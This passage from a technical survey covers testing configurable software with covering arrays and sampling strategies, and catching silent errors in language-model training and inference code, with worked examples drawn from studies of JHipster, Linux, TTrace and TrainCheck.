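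The solution is to build the array with the rule in place, and seven runs are enough here. Every option is on in run 1. The GPU is also on in runs 2, 3 and 4, and fast attention in runs 2 and 3. Each of the other eight options is also on in a different pair of runs from 2 to 7, including at least one of runs 5, 6 and 7. Each option is off in its remaining runs. Fast attention is then never on without the GPU, and every allowed pair of settings occurs.

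Six runs would be too few. Under the rule, the GPU must be on in more runs than fast attention, so they cannot both be on in exactly three of the six runs. In an example by Serra and colleagues, having one option that is not on in exactly three runs reduces the number of options that six runs can cover from ten to seven.

A rule can also reduce the number of runs needed by removing pairs that would otherwise need testing. In another example, with five on/off options, the minimum is six runs with zero or one rule, five with two rules, and six again with three. With rules, finding the smallest array is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

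Rules also invalidate the formula for random testing. The Toybox warning that required LSM_NONE appeared in only four of Mordahl and colleagues' 1,000 random configurations. At that rate, a tester would need about 750 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing the warning. A pairwise array always includes LSM_NONE, because it must combine LSM_NONE with each setting that the rules allow.

### How close existing algorithms come to the minimum

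Until recently, researchers could judge an algorithm for large systems only by comparing its results with those of other algorithms, all of which might have used far more configurations than necessary. *How Low Can We Go?* (Krupke, Perk and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to prove that a set of configurations is the smallest that can cover every allowed pair.

They look for pairs of settings that can't occur in the same configuration, since each of these needs a configuration of its own. For example, suppose a program has options A, B and C, and A and C can't both be on. Consider these five pairs:

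- A on, B on
- A on, B off
- A off, C off
- B on, C on
- B off, C on

No valid configuration contains two of these five pairs. For instance, the first and fourth would require A and C to be on together, which the rule forbids. Any pairwise sample therefore needs at least five configurations, and five are enough, whereas four would be enough without the rule.

Krupke and colleagues' program, SampLNS, searches for large sets of such pairs while trying to shrink an existing sample. It removes some configurations, finds the smallest replacement that restores the lost pairs, and repeats. This works because most pairs appear in many configurations. Removing half of a sample for the operating system FreeBSD lost only about 0.3% of its coverage. If the sample shrinks to the size of the lower bound, it is as small as possible.

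The tests covered 47 systems with 9 to 1,408 options, from areas such as finance, games and system software. The best result from five earlier algorithms matched the lower bound on sample size for only seven systems. SampLNS matched it for at least 26 in 15-minute runs and for 30 with up to three hours. It found smaller samples than the earlier algorithms for 40 systems, and its samples were 22% smaller on average.

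| System | Options | Best earlier sample | Best SampLNS sample | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| axTLS | 96 | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| uClibc (2008) | 263 | 505 | 505 | 505 |
| Toybox (2020) | 334 | 18 | 13 | 8 |
| BusyBox (2020) | 1,050 | 33 | 20 | 19 |
| EMBToolkit | 1,179 | 1,881 | 1,872 | 1,872 |
| FreeBSD 8.0.0 | 1,397 | 76 | 41 | 30 |

The best earlier algorithm, YASA, typically produced samples 42% larger than the lower bound, even with 15 minutes to improve them. The samples may be closer than that to the minimum possible size, because for systems such as Toybox and FreeBSD the minimum could be well above the bound.

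The table also shows how much a system's rules for combining options can affect the number of configurations needed. uClibc needs 505 configurations, but would need only 12 if its 263 options combined freely. One possible reason is that some menus require the user to pick exactly one item. Such a menu of 20 on/off options behaves like a single option with 20 values, so covering every combination of two such menus requires 20 × 20 = 400 configurations.

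The tests did not include the Linux kernel, and Krupke and colleagues don't expect to prove minimum sample sizes for systems that large. Kuhn and colleagues also point out that a larger pairwise array is likely to cover more triples by chance, so it may catch some faults that a minimal one misses.

### Finding the combination responsible

When a run fails, the tester still has to work out which settings caused the failure. Run 3 contains 45 pairs of settings, and any of them could be responsible.

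Kuhn and colleagues recommend first ruling out every combination that appears in a passing run, because a combination that always causes a failure can't appear in one. Thirty of run 3's pairs also appear in the five passing runs, which leaves 15 pairs as possible causes, including batching on with position correction off. No single setting causes the failure on its own, because each of run 3's ten settings also appears in a passing run.

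The tester can then compare run 3 with the script's default configuration, which passes. They differ in five options: batching, position correction, weight processing, fast attention and the template. Three more runs narrow these down:

1. Repeat run 3 with weight processing, fast attention and the template turned off. It still fails, so the failure doesn't need any of them to be on.
2. Turn batching off as well. The run passes, so batching has to be on.
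3. Turn batching back on and turn position correction on. The run passes again, so the correction has to be off.

The failure might still require one of the settings that run 3 shares with the default, such as full precision. To check, the tester can keep batching on and the correction off, and reverse the other eight settings of run 3. If the run still fails, none of those eight was necessary. The search takes ten runs, including the original six, and assumes the script has only one fault.

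Elimination can mislead if other settings hide the fault. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a program returns a correct result whenever *a* and *b* are both on. Otherwise, if *c* and *d* are both on, it reaches a faulty line. With all four on, the program never reaches that line and the test passes, so elimination rules out the pair "*c* on, *d* on" as the cause. The analysis instead reports two triples: *c* and *d* on with *a* off, and *c* and *d* on with *b* off. Both cause the failure, but a programmer has to read the code to see that they lead to the same faulty line.

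The method also assumes that the same settings and inputs always give the same result. If a language model's output is sampled at random, a fault may appear in one run and not in the next, and a passing run would wrongly rule out the combination that causes the fault. The tester can fix the random seed or repeat each run.

*Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) studies arrays designed to let testers identify the faulty combination from the test results, without a separate search, even when some settings can't be combined.

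### What full coverage guarantees

If a failure depends on at most *t* of the listed options having particular values, an array with t-way coverage must include a run with those values. For that run to reveal the fault, four conditions have to hold:

- The fault has degree *t* or less, counting only options and values in the array. The six-run array might miss a fault of degree three, since it lacks 31% of the triples. It would also miss a fault that occurs only at one batch size if "batching on" always means eight prompts.
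- No other setting in the run masks the fault.
- The test inputs exercise it. In run 3, this takes prompts of different lengths.
- An oracle notices the wrong result. A test that looks only for crashes would pass run 3.

Masking is a particular danger in run 1, which turns every option on. For 15 of the 45 pairs of options, run 1 is the only run in which both are on. If an unrelated fault crashed run 1 early, those 15 combinations would remain untested, even though the array's design has full coverage. The tester would have to fix the crash and repeat the run, or test those combinations in other runs.

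If all six runs pass and the last three conditions hold, the script has no fault of degree one or two among these ten options that the test prompts could trigger. This guarantee doesn't depend on how common faults of each degree are. Their frequency matters only for choosing *t*, and the bug studies suggest that testing all pairs catches many faults but not all.

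## Experiments comparing ways to choose which configurations to test

A covering array guarantees a run for every small combination of settings, but a simpler rule might find as many real faults with less work. Researchers call any rule for choosing configurations a sampling strategy. They usually compare strategies by counting how many known faults each strategy's configurations would trigger.

### Seven strategies on four options

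Four options from the GPT-2 script (batching, position correction, reduced precision and the template) give 16 configurations. The table shows each configuration as four digits in that order, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The padding fault occurs in the four configurations that begin with 10, where batching is on and position correction is off.

| Strategy | Rule | Example | Triggers the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
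| Most-enabled-disabled | Turn everything on, then everything off | 1111, 0000 | No |
| One-enabled | Turn on one option at a time, with the rest off | 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 | Yes |
| One-disabled | Turn off one option at a time, with the rest on | 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 | Yes |
| Statement coverage | Include every optional piece of code at least once | 1111, 1101 | No |
| Pairwise (t-way with *t* = 2) | Cover every pair of settings | 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 | Yes |
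| Random | Draw different configurations by chance | Any four | 73% of the time |
| Dissimilarity | Pick configurations that differ in many options | 0000, 1111, 1010, 0101 | Yes |

The statement-coverage example assumes that each option has code that runs only when it is on, and that reduced precision also has code that runs only when it is off. Position correction has no code of the second kind, so covering every statement does not require testing with it off. Dissimilarity sampling found the fault by luck, since the configurations 0000, 1111, 1100 and 0011 differ from one another just as much and miss it.

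One-enabled sampling is not the same as changing one default at a time, which misses this fault because position correction is on by default.

When there are at least three options and they combine freely, one-disabled sampling covers every pair of settings except "both off", and one-enabled sampling covers every pair except "both on". Together they achieve pairwise coverage, but they need 200 runs for 100 options, while ten runs are enough for a covering array.

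### Ten strategies on known faults in C programs

In *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems*, Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues (2016) used 135 known faults from 24 C programs to compare all the strategies above except dissimilarity. They tested t-way sampling for sets of two to six options. To avoid favoring any strategy, they chose faults that developers had found and fixed, or that were found by tools able to analyze all configurations at once. Thirty of the faults came from Abal and colleagues' Linux collection. Across all 135 faults, the most common types were syntax errors (34%) and memory leaks (22%).

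The team generated a separate sample for each source file, using only the options named in that file. They then checked whether any configuration in the sample met the conditions for the fault. They assumed that a suitable test or bug detector would find the fault, and did not run one.

| Strategy | Share of the 135 faults |
|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 67% |
| Most-enabled-disabled, one-enabled, one-disabled | 78–80% each |
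| Random (average over many sample sizes) | 92% |
| Pairwise, three-way, four-way | More than 92% each |
| Five-way, six-way | 100% |

Two configurations could do so well because 78 of the 135 faults in the collection need only certain options on and another 27 need only certain options off. Most-enabled-disabled sampling triggers all 105 of these, 78% of the collection, if the options combine freely. It misses the other 30, which, like the padding fault, need some options on and others off.

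Average sample sizes ranged from 1.3 configurations per file for most-enabled-disabled to 10 for six-way sampling. Medeiros and colleagues ranked the strategies by configurations needed per fault found, which put most-enabled-disabled first, pairwise second and six-way last. This measure favors small samples and does not penalize missed faults. A tester who can run more configurations might prefer combining pairwise and one-disabled sampling, which found 131 faults with 3.5 configurations per file.

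As a check, the team ran a bug detector on sampled configurations of 16 other programs and counted 96 configuration-dependent warnings. One appeared only when eight particular options were off. Six-way sampling missed it, but most-enabled-disabled sampling caught it with two configurations. A fault that depends on many options can therefore be easy to find if it requires all of them to be off.

### How realistic conditions changed the results

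The first experiment treated each file separately and ignored rules about which options can be combined, options that enter a file through shared header files, and build instructions that leave out whole files. Medeiros and colleagues then dropped these simplifications one at a time, using 47 of the faults, all from Linux and BusyBox. Each table cell gives the number of faults found, with the number of configurations in parentheses. A dash means the strategy was not feasible.

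| Strategy | With rules (per file) | With header files (per file) | With build instructions (per file) | Whole program at once (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-enabled-disabled | 23 (1.4) | 27 (1.4) | 26 (1.4) | 27 (2) |
| One-enabled | 30 (1.1) | 31 (890) | 20 (2.3) | 31 (7,943) |
| One-disabled | 38 (1.1) | 39 (890) | 39 (2.3) | 39 (7,943) |
| Statement coverage | 32 (4.1) | – | 25 (1.3) | – |
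| Random | 39 (4.1) | 40 (17.2) | 41 (4.2) | 29 (8,123) |
| Pairwise | 33 (30) | 39 (936) | 33 (2.8) | – |
| Three-way | – | 43 (1,218) | 42 (3.9) | – |
| Six-way | – | – | 47 (12) | – |

Rules hurt t-way sampling the most. Pairwise sampling found 39 of these faults without rules but only 33 with them. It missed some faults it should have been certain to find, because the program that built the samples left out some allowed pairs. Three-way sampling of Linux ran out of memory on a machine with 120 gigabytes.

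Including header files in the analysis raised the average number of options in a Linux file from 3 to about 241, which made most samples hundreds of times larger. Including build instructions had a smaller effect on sample size but made faults harder to trigger, because the file containing the fault also had to be part of the program. The share of faults that a single setting could trigger fell from 40% to 17%.

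Sampling configurations of the whole program at once can expose faults that span several files. In a test on seven such Linux faults, one-enabled and one-disabled sampling each found all seven, while most-enabled-disabled sampling found five with only two configurations.

Most-enabled-disabled came first in the published rankings under three of the four conditions and second under the other. Medeiros and colleagues recommend it when rules, header files or whole-program analysis matter. But with rules in force, it found fewer than half of the faults. The ranking for that condition also conflicts with the published counts. One-disabled sampling was ranked fourth, but it should have ranked above most-enabled-disabled because it found more faults with fewer configurations.

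### A program tested in every configuration

A collection of known faults may omit faults that nobody has noticed. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, avoided much of this problem by testing JHipster exhaustively. JHipster generates the code for a web application from the user's choice of database, login method and other components. The version they studied had 162,508 valid configurations. They excluded some, such as those using the commercial Oracle database, and tested all of the remaining 26,256.

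For each configuration, the team generated an application, compiled it, built it and ran its tests. Compilation or building failed in 9,376 cases (35.7%). The team then searched the results for combinations of options that always failed and compared these with JHipster's bug reports. Six faults accounted for nearly all the failures; five depended on two options and one on four. Another 242 failures came from the testing equipment and tools.

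The faults differed greatly in how many configurations they affected. Combining the MariaDB database with the Gradle build tool broke 3,519 configurations because a template lacked a dependency. Combining MongoDB with social login broke only 128, about one in 200 configurations, because a line of code was missing. Both faults have degree two, meaning that a combination of two options triggers them. A pairwise sample therefore has to include a configuration with both MongoDB and social login, but a few hundred random configurations could miss that combination.

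Because the team already knew the six faults, it could count how many each strategy found. Several strategies involve random choices, so the table gives averages for them.

| Strategy | Configurations | Faults found | Random, same size | Dissimilarity, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-enabled-disabled | 2 | 0.7 | – | – |
| One-way (every setting once) | 8 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| JHipster developers' own choice | 12 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
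| One-disabled | 34 | 2.4 | – | – |
| One-enabled | 34 | 3.1 | – | – |
| Pairwise | 41 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Three-way | 126 | 6 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Four-way | 374 | 6 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| All most-enabled-disabled | 574 | 2 | – | – |
| All one-disabled | 922 | 5 | – | – |
| All one-enabled | 2,340 | 6 | – | – |

The last three rows exist because of JHipster's rules. A user can pick only one database, so there are many ways to turn one option off and leave as many others on as possible. The 34-configuration sample includes one such configuration for each option, chosen at random, and the 922-configuration sample includes them all. The larger sample still missed a fault, although it was more than 20 times the size of the pairwise sample.

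Random sampling did nearly as well as t-way sampling. Pairwise sampling was certain to find the five faults that depend on two options. Three-way sampling also found the fault that depends on four options, but this was partly luck. Dissimilarity sampling did slightly better than random sampling when 12 or 41 configurations were tested, but worse with 126 or 374.

The developers chose their 12 configurations mainly for popularity, and all 12 passed. They told the researchers that a random sample might miss a fault in a very popular configuration, which would force an emergency release. Their own sample covered popular configurations but did not reveal that more than a third of the configurations tested in the study were broken.

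Exhaustive testing took 4,376 hours of processor time, spread over 80 machines and four nights, and used 5.2 terabytes of disk space. Building a system that could test any configuration automatically took eight person-months. At about ten minutes per configuration, the 41 pairwise configurations would need about seven hours of processor time. Much of the human work would remain, because the test system would still have to handle every option in the sample.

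### Why the two studies rank strategies differently

Most-enabled-disabled sampling found about 78% of the faults in the C programs but an average of only 11% in JHipster. One-disabled sampling fell from about 79% to 40%. Several differences between the studies probably contributed:

- **Fault types.** In the C collection, 75 of the 135 faults depended on a single option, and all the simple strategies are good at finding those. JHipster had no such faults.
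- **Rules.** The main experiment on C programs let options combine freely. In JHipster, many options are alternatives, so a configuration with "everything on" does not exist.
- **Scope.** The C samples covered one file at a time, often with only a few options. The JHipster samples covered the whole program.
- **Ties.** When several configurations had the most options on, Medeiros and colleagues took the first one their software returned in the experiment with rules. Halin and colleagues tried this on JHipster and found no faults, so they chose at random instead.

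How much the two studies appear to disagree depends on the measure. In JHipster, most-enabled-disabled also ranks first on configurations tested per fault found, at about three, but it ranks last among the automatic strategies on the number of faults found. Halin and colleagues recommend starting with most-enabled-disabled and continuing with pairwise sampling, which did well in both studies.

JHipster may be the better guide to AI research code, where settings such as the inference backend or number format also involve choosing one of several options. But it is a single program with six faults, so small differences between strategies in the table could easily reverse for other programs.

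### Covering combinations of code

Pairwise sampling can waste runs on options that have no effect in a given configuration. *T-Wise Presence Condition Coverage and Sampling for Configurable Systems* (Krieter, Thüm and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with slightly altered code from BusyBox's file-transfer program. One line creates a variable if the option BLOCKSIZE is on, and a later line prints it if DEBUG is on. With DEBUG on and BLOCKSIZE off, the later line refers to a variable that doesn't exist.

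The fault has degree four rather than two because both lines are inside a larger block, which the program includes only if TFTP is on and at least one of GET and PUT is on. One pairwise sample of seven configurations included one with DEBUG on and BLOCKSIZE off, but TFTP was off in that configuration, so the faulty code was absent.

A presence condition states which settings include a line of code in the program. Writing ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the two conditions are:

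- Creating the variable: (GET ∨ PUT) ∧ TFTP ∧ BLOCKSIZE
- Printing the variable: (GET ∨ PUT) ∧ TFTP ∧ DEBUG

Pairwise presence-condition coverage requires every possible combination of two such lines being present or absent. One of these is the printing line without the creating line, which requires

(GET ∨ PUT) ∧ TFTP ∧ DEBUG ∧ ¬BLOCKSIZE.

The fault occurs under exactly this condition, so any sample with this coverage must trigger it. In the example, five configurations were enough. The method would also suit the padding fault if the batching and position-correction code were separate blocks, because it would have to include a configuration with the first block but not the second, which statement coverage does not require.

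Krieter and colleagues tested the idea on 52 faults from the collection of C programs. They generated 100 samples for each program and counted a fault as found only if every sample included it.

| Method | Faults found | Average configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Every setting once | 36 | 2.0 |
| Every presence condition met once and unmet once | 41 | 7.5 |
| Pairs of settings | 47 | 16.7 |
| Pairs of presence conditions | 51 | 65.7 |

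The new method found more faults, but its samples were about four times as large. Krieter and colleagues acknowledge that the larger samples might explain the difference. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of configurations. The experiment also left out rules about which options can be combined.

On six other programs with known rules, the presence-condition samples were on average 26% smaller than ordinary pairwise samples, although for BusyBox they were twice as large. The experiment measured coverage, not faults. Ordinary pairwise samples already covered about 98% or more of the pairs of presence conditions, so there was limited room for improvement. The experiment also showed that pairwise sampling of a whole Linux version, which was infeasible in the 2016 study, had become possible by 2022. The samples averaged 493 configurations for an older version with 6,888 options.

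### Newer comparisons

*Towards Comprehensive Sampling of SMT Solutions* (2025) presents PanSampler, a tool that finds varied solutions to a logical formula. The researchers wrote each program's options, and the rules restricting them, as a formula whose solutions were all valid configurations. PanSampler generates a batch of solutions, keeps the one that exercises the most new parts of the formula, and repeats. On nine real programs with known faults, PanSampler found at least 70% of the faults in every program, while each of three similar tools reached that level in at most four. On the programs where the two stronger of these tools also reached 70%, PanSampler needed 33% to 76% fewer configurations than the better of the two.

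This is good evidence that variety helps, since the other methods in the comparison tend to produce many similar configurations. But the comparison did not include pairwise or ordinary random sampling, so it doesn't show whether PanSampler would beat the strategies that did best on JHipster.

In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked how well a tester can predict a sample's success before running it. They generated 295,624 samples of between 2 and 50 tests for eight programs, using random selection and a version of it that favors variety. They compared the faults each sample found with measures such as the share of pairs or triples it covered.

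Among the simple coverage measures, the share of triples covered was the best predictor. Samples often cover nearly all pairs, so pair coverage can't distinguish good samples from better ones, and sets of four or more are so numerous that every small sample covers few of them. For random samples, triple coverage explained an average of 59% of the variation in faults found, ranging from 4% in one test of the compression program gzip to 95% in one of the search program grep. When all the listed options were used, the figure was 81% for real Linux faults and 59% for real BusyBox faults.

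Sample size may explain part of this relationship, because 50 tests will usually cover more triples and find more faults than two tests. Because the range is wide, a tester also can't assume that high coverage will predict success in a new program.

### What changes when the faults are silent

All these comparisons depend on detecting the fault. Medeiros et al. and Krieter et al. assumed that faults would be detected, while Halin et al. relied on failed compilations and builds. JHipster's automatic tests ran only about 45% of the Java code and 32% of the JavaScript code. An application that built successfully but stored the wrong data could have passed, so JHipster may have more than the six faults.

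Tests can run faulty code without revealing the fault. The four-way tests of train-control software in *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* missed 40% of the inserted faults on average, although they ran 88% of the code. If the faults were spread evenly through the code, most of the missed faults were in code that the tests ran, but with values that produced no visible error.

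A sampling strategy can find a silent fault only if it selects a failing configuration and the tester's check notices the wrong result. Suppose the check notices a particular fault in 30% of failing runs, independently each time. With *m* failing runs, the chance of catching it is

1 − 0.7ᵐ.

A check that detects the fault in 30% of failing runs has a 97% chance of detecting it at least once in ten failing runs. The six-run array for the GPT-2 script triggers the padding fault only once, so an unreliable check would probably miss it. Forty random runs would trigger it about ten times. A small covering array is therefore most useful when the check is reliable. When it isn't, larger samples or repeated runs with different inputs work better, though repetition doesn't help if the check can never detect the fault.

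In JHipster, developers could usually trace a fault from one failed build, so finding more failing configurations added little. Halin and colleagues suggest that when the cause is less obvious, many failures may help a statistical search find the settings responsible.

Testing configurations that differ in only one option may also make silent faults easier to detect. A cache shouldn't change the output, so if turning it off does, the tester has good reason to suspect the cache. Two rows of a covering array usually differ in several options, some of which should change the output, so a difference between their outputs may not indicate a fault. One-disabled sampling makes single-option comparisons easy if the tester also runs the configuration with every option enabled. None of these experiments measured that advantage, because they counted a fault as found as soon as one configuration triggered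 it.

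## Experiments on detecting errors that give no warning

A silent fault goes unnoticed without an oracle that recognizes wrong output. During training, developers mostly rely on the loss curve, which is a weak oracle. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software before long runs. Across three frameworks and five models, the system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent ones occurred in runs that passed a check for stable training. In one case, the software loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with some of its matrices transposed (rows and columns swapped). Their shapes were still correct because the matrices are square. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell as it normally does.

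### Comparing a distributed run with a simple one

Comparing a program's output with that of a reference implementation is a more sensitive way to detect errors. Large models train on many GPUs. Besides pipeline parallelism, the software can use tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers, and context parallelism, which splits long texts. A mistake in dividing or recombining the work can change the trained model without stopping the run.

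Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, check this code by comparing one training step on several GPUs with the same step on a single GPU, where nothing has to be divided. Their tool works in five steps:

1. It runs the single-GPU reference twice, the second time with tiny random changes to the input, about as large as the rounding error in one number. The differences between the two runs show how much rounding error to expect in each intermediate array, and the tool sets its thresholds accordingly.
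2. The user describes how the distributed version divides each array.
3. The tool runs one training step in both versions, with the same weights and data, and saves the activations, gradients and updated weights.
4. It reassembles the pieces from the different GPUs and compares each full array with its counterpart. This requires some bookkeeping, since one GPU's "layer 0" may be the model's layer 4.
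5. If arrays differ by more than their thresholds, it repeats the step but overwrites the input to every module with the same values in both versions. An error in one module can then no longer spread to the next, so the faulty module stands out.

The tool compares a reference array *A* with its counterpart *B* by computing ‖*A* − *B*‖/‖*A*‖, the size of their difference relative to the size of *A*. A single fixed threshold would not work because rounding errors build up from layer to layer. The team proves that, under certain assumptions, the expected error in the activations grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. For gradients, the bound grows by a constant factor *C* with each layer they pass back through. Over 128 layers, a *C* of 1.01 multiplies the error by less than 4, but a *C* of 1.1 would multiply it by about 200,000 and hide any bug. The team argues that *C* is close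 to 1 when training is numerically stable. In its measurements, rounding errors stayed near the precision of the number format, while the errors from two bugs were around 100 times that precision.

One of those bugs affected the table of word vectors under tensor parallelism. Each GPU holds the vectors for part of the vocabulary, and a mask marks the tokens it should leave to the others. The mask was wrong, so the model looked up wrong vectors. The loss curve took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the correct one by 3%. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds, after one step. The error was largest in the first few layers and faded as later, correct layers processed it, which may be why the loss changed so little.

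TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that the team reproduced from Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library. The team then tried different combinations of parallelism settings on the latest releases and found three new bugs, which NVIDIA confirmed. One of them, which produced wrong gradients in normalization layers, is listed under tensor and context parallelism together. Judging by their descriptions, three of the known bugs also involved two settings, such as tensor parallelism with 8-bit numbers. TTrace checks only the configuration it runs on, so it can find such bugs only when someone tries the right combination.

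The reference has to fit on one device, so testing a very large model means testing a smaller version of it. One training step also can't reveal a fault that needs many steps to develop. The experiments include correct distributed runs but give no false-alarm rate over a wide range of configurations.

*Ekka* applies the same idea to the inference engines vLLM and SGLang, with Hugging Face's code as the reference. The engines organize their code differently, so a language model matches the corresponding parts. On 17 reproduced silent errors, the tool included the faulty part among its top three candidates in 80% of first attempts. It is less suited to timing faults and hardware corruption, which may not produce the same difference twice.

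### When the reference doesn't settle the matter

A tolerance can hide a fault even if the reference is correct. Wen and colleagues compare gradients with a 32-bit reference and allow an error of up to four times the measured noise. Errors reached 3.44 times the noise in steps without a known defect, and started at 4.35 times the noise in defective steps that failed the check. The second figure excludes any defective steps that passed, so it doesn't show how many the check missed. For some other checks, the system inserts a fault into a copy of the data and accepts a pass only if the check catches that fault, which guards against checks that can never fail.

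The reference can also contain the same error as the program under test. To reduce this risk, Wen and colleagues run theirs on a CPU, one document at a time, so that it shares no GPU routines, parallelism or batching with the training framework. But some frameworks use the same Hugging Face model code as the reference, so the comparison can't detect bugs in that code. One of the five models had no Hugging Face implementation, so the comparison didn't cover its layers.

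*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* reports 31 silent bugs, 30 of which a comparison between a CPU and a GPU would have missed. Presumably most of these bugs gave the same wrong answer on both devices. A comparison therefore tests only the code that differs between the two sides.

### Rules learned from correct runs

Some training programs have no trusted reference. A different team, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, built a tool called TrainCheck that learns rules from programs that work, such as official tutorials, and raises an alarm when a new run breaks one. It learns them as follows:

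1. It records function calls and changes to the model and the optimizer, the code that updates the weights.
2. It proposes rules from five templates. One template is that two values should always be equal, and another is that a certain event should always happen during a certain function call.
3. It collects the cases in which each proposed rule held and those in which it failed.
4. It looks for a condition that separates the two groups. If it finds one, it attaches the condition to the rule, and otherwise it discards the rule.

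The last step matters because a useful rule may apply only rarely. In 2022, a bug affected the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. The software split most layers among GPUs but kept a full copy of the small normalization layers on each one. These copies should have stayed identical, but the optimizer limited their very large gradients only on the first GPU, so the copies diverged. The loss looked normal, and nobody noticed the bug for ten days.

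A rule that weights must be equal on different GPUs would have caught this, but it is false for every layer that the software splits. In the example runs, the rule failed 38 times for each time it held, so a tool that kept only rules that usually hold would have dropped it. TrainCheck learned from a run on just two GPUs, with a different number format, that the rule applied to weights marked as not split. When the team reproduced the bug, TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third training step, one step after the bug took effect.

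TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 reproduced silent errors, each within one training step. Detectors that monitored measures such as loss and accuracy caught two in total. Some of the 18 depended on settings. In one, a fast attention routine left dropout on during evaluation, so the results varied from run to run. In another, the code that prepares images for the Pixtral model returned only the first item of each batch. TrainCheck caught this error using a rule, learned from a program for a different model, that the output should contain as many items as the input.

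The two missed errors were a miscalculated number of training steps, which ended training early, and a faulty checkpoint that lacked some weights. TrainCheck does not track ordinary Python numbers or variables inside functions. This would be a serious gap in evaluation code, where a wrong score is often an ordinary Python number.

The team also traced six previously undiagnosed bugs from open GitHub issues. Users had already noticed that something was wrong, so these bugs are better evidence that the rules help with diagnosis than that they catch errors nobody suspects.

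Runs under other settings turned out to be a good source of rules. The team took the errors that TrainCheck could detect and varied where the rules came from:

| Source of the rules | Programs or runs | Errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Same program under other configurations | 2 | 91% |
| Similar programs | 2 | 82% |
| Randomly chosen tutorials | 5 | 76% |

The runs in the first row came from configurations in which the error had not appeared. A covering array produces many such runs, so its passing runs could supply rules for judging the rest.

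Learned rules can also be false. In ordinary software, *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (2026) reports that 38 of 50 sampled rules from Daikon, a well-known rule-learning tool, were not valid in general, compared with 9 of 50 from a newer tool. On programs without known bugs, TrainCheck's false-alarm rate was below 2% when it had learned from five or six programs, and below 5% with two or three. Six programs produce about 3,000 rules, so if the rate counts rules, 2% would mean about 60 rules raising false alarms. TrainCheck's team suggests using about 100 of the most important rules.

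Alarms also need a reader who can tell which ones matter. In one of the six GitHub cases, TrainCheck had learned its rules from a single, quite different program. It raised 100 alarms, of which 52 pointed to the bug. Another 26 reported that the program never called a function that its model doesn't use, and were easy to dismiss.

If every example program contains the same error, TrainCheck can infer a rule that treats the error as correct. Handwritten rules, such as nnterp's checks when a model loads, avoid this problem but cover only the errors that the programmer anticipated. TrainCheck also can't inspect the inside of code that PyTorch has compiled or of routines written in lower-level languages, which include many fast attention routines. It stores a short fingerprint of each array instead of the numbers. Fingerprints show whether two arrays are identical but not how much they differ,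 so the tool can't ignore small differences caused by rounding.

### Relations between runs

Metamorphic testing, a method from software testing, compares two runs of the same program that should agree or differ in a predictable way. It requires neither a second implementation nor a set of examples.

Stopping a training run and resuming it shouldn't change the outcome. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer for a model called GLM-5.3-Flash lost its step count after a resume if its data was stored in CPU memory. The loss then differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run. Repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%, so chance could not explain the gap. NVIDIA has a similar test for one of its own tools, with a 1% tolerance that would have caught this bug but would miss an error 50 times larger than the noise measured here.

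Another of their tests trains a model for one step at a learning rate of zero and then exports it. The exported weights must match the originals exactly, since a rate of zero leaves them unchanged. The test exposes errors in converting the model between file formats without requiring anyone to know what the trained weights should be. However, a faulty exporter that always wrote out the original weights would also pass. Catching that would take a second test, with a learning rate above zero, to confirm that the exported weights change.

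For the GPT-2 script, the natural relation is that a prompt should produce the same activation alone and in a batch. At 16-bit precision, the two will rarely match exactly, so the test needs a tolerance. *Ekka* sets one by comparing two distances from a 32-bit reference:

ratio = (distance of the tested result) / (distance of a trusted 16-bit result).

The denominator shows how much error the lower precision causes by itself. Here, the trusted result can be the same prompt run alone. Suppose an activation has only two entries, with these invented values:

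| Run | Activation | Distance from 32-bit result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, alone | (3, 4) | 0 | – |
| 16-bit, alone | (3.02, 4) | 0.02 | 1 |
| 16-bit, in a batch, correction on | (3, 4.024) | 0.024 | 1.2 |
| 16-bit, in a batch, correction off | (3.18, 4.24) | 0.3 | 15 |

In the last row, the entries are off by 0.18 and 0.24, so the distance is √(0.18² + 0.24²) = 0.3, and 0.3/0.02 = 15. *Ekka* uses a limit of 1.5, which passes the batch with correct positions and fails the batch with shifted positions. A fixed tolerance of 0.5 would have passed both batches, and one of 0.01 would have failed both.

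The limit of 1.5 fits the inference engines well. At least 99% of the comparisons between correct parts gave a ratio of 1.41 or less, while the faulty parts gave ratios of 3.13 or more. A researcher with a different program should measure the ratio on correct runs before adopting that limit. When a script saves thousands of activations, the ratio will also occasionally exceed the limit by chance. *Ekka* therefore looks for the first point in the model where the ratio rises and stays high.

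Any test for this fault needs prompts of different lengths. The relation can't reveal an error that affects both runs equally. If the script padded every prompt to a fixed width, even those it ran alone, both activations would have the same shifted positions and the test would pass.

### Altering only the reasoning

After Anthropic accidentally trained on chains of thought, Redwood Research suggested a test that relies on another such relation. If the reward code can't read a model's reasoning, changing only the reasoning can't change the score. Redwood Research estimates that a process to catch most faulty training tasks beforehand would take a couple of person-weeks to build, but it reports no trial of this proposal.

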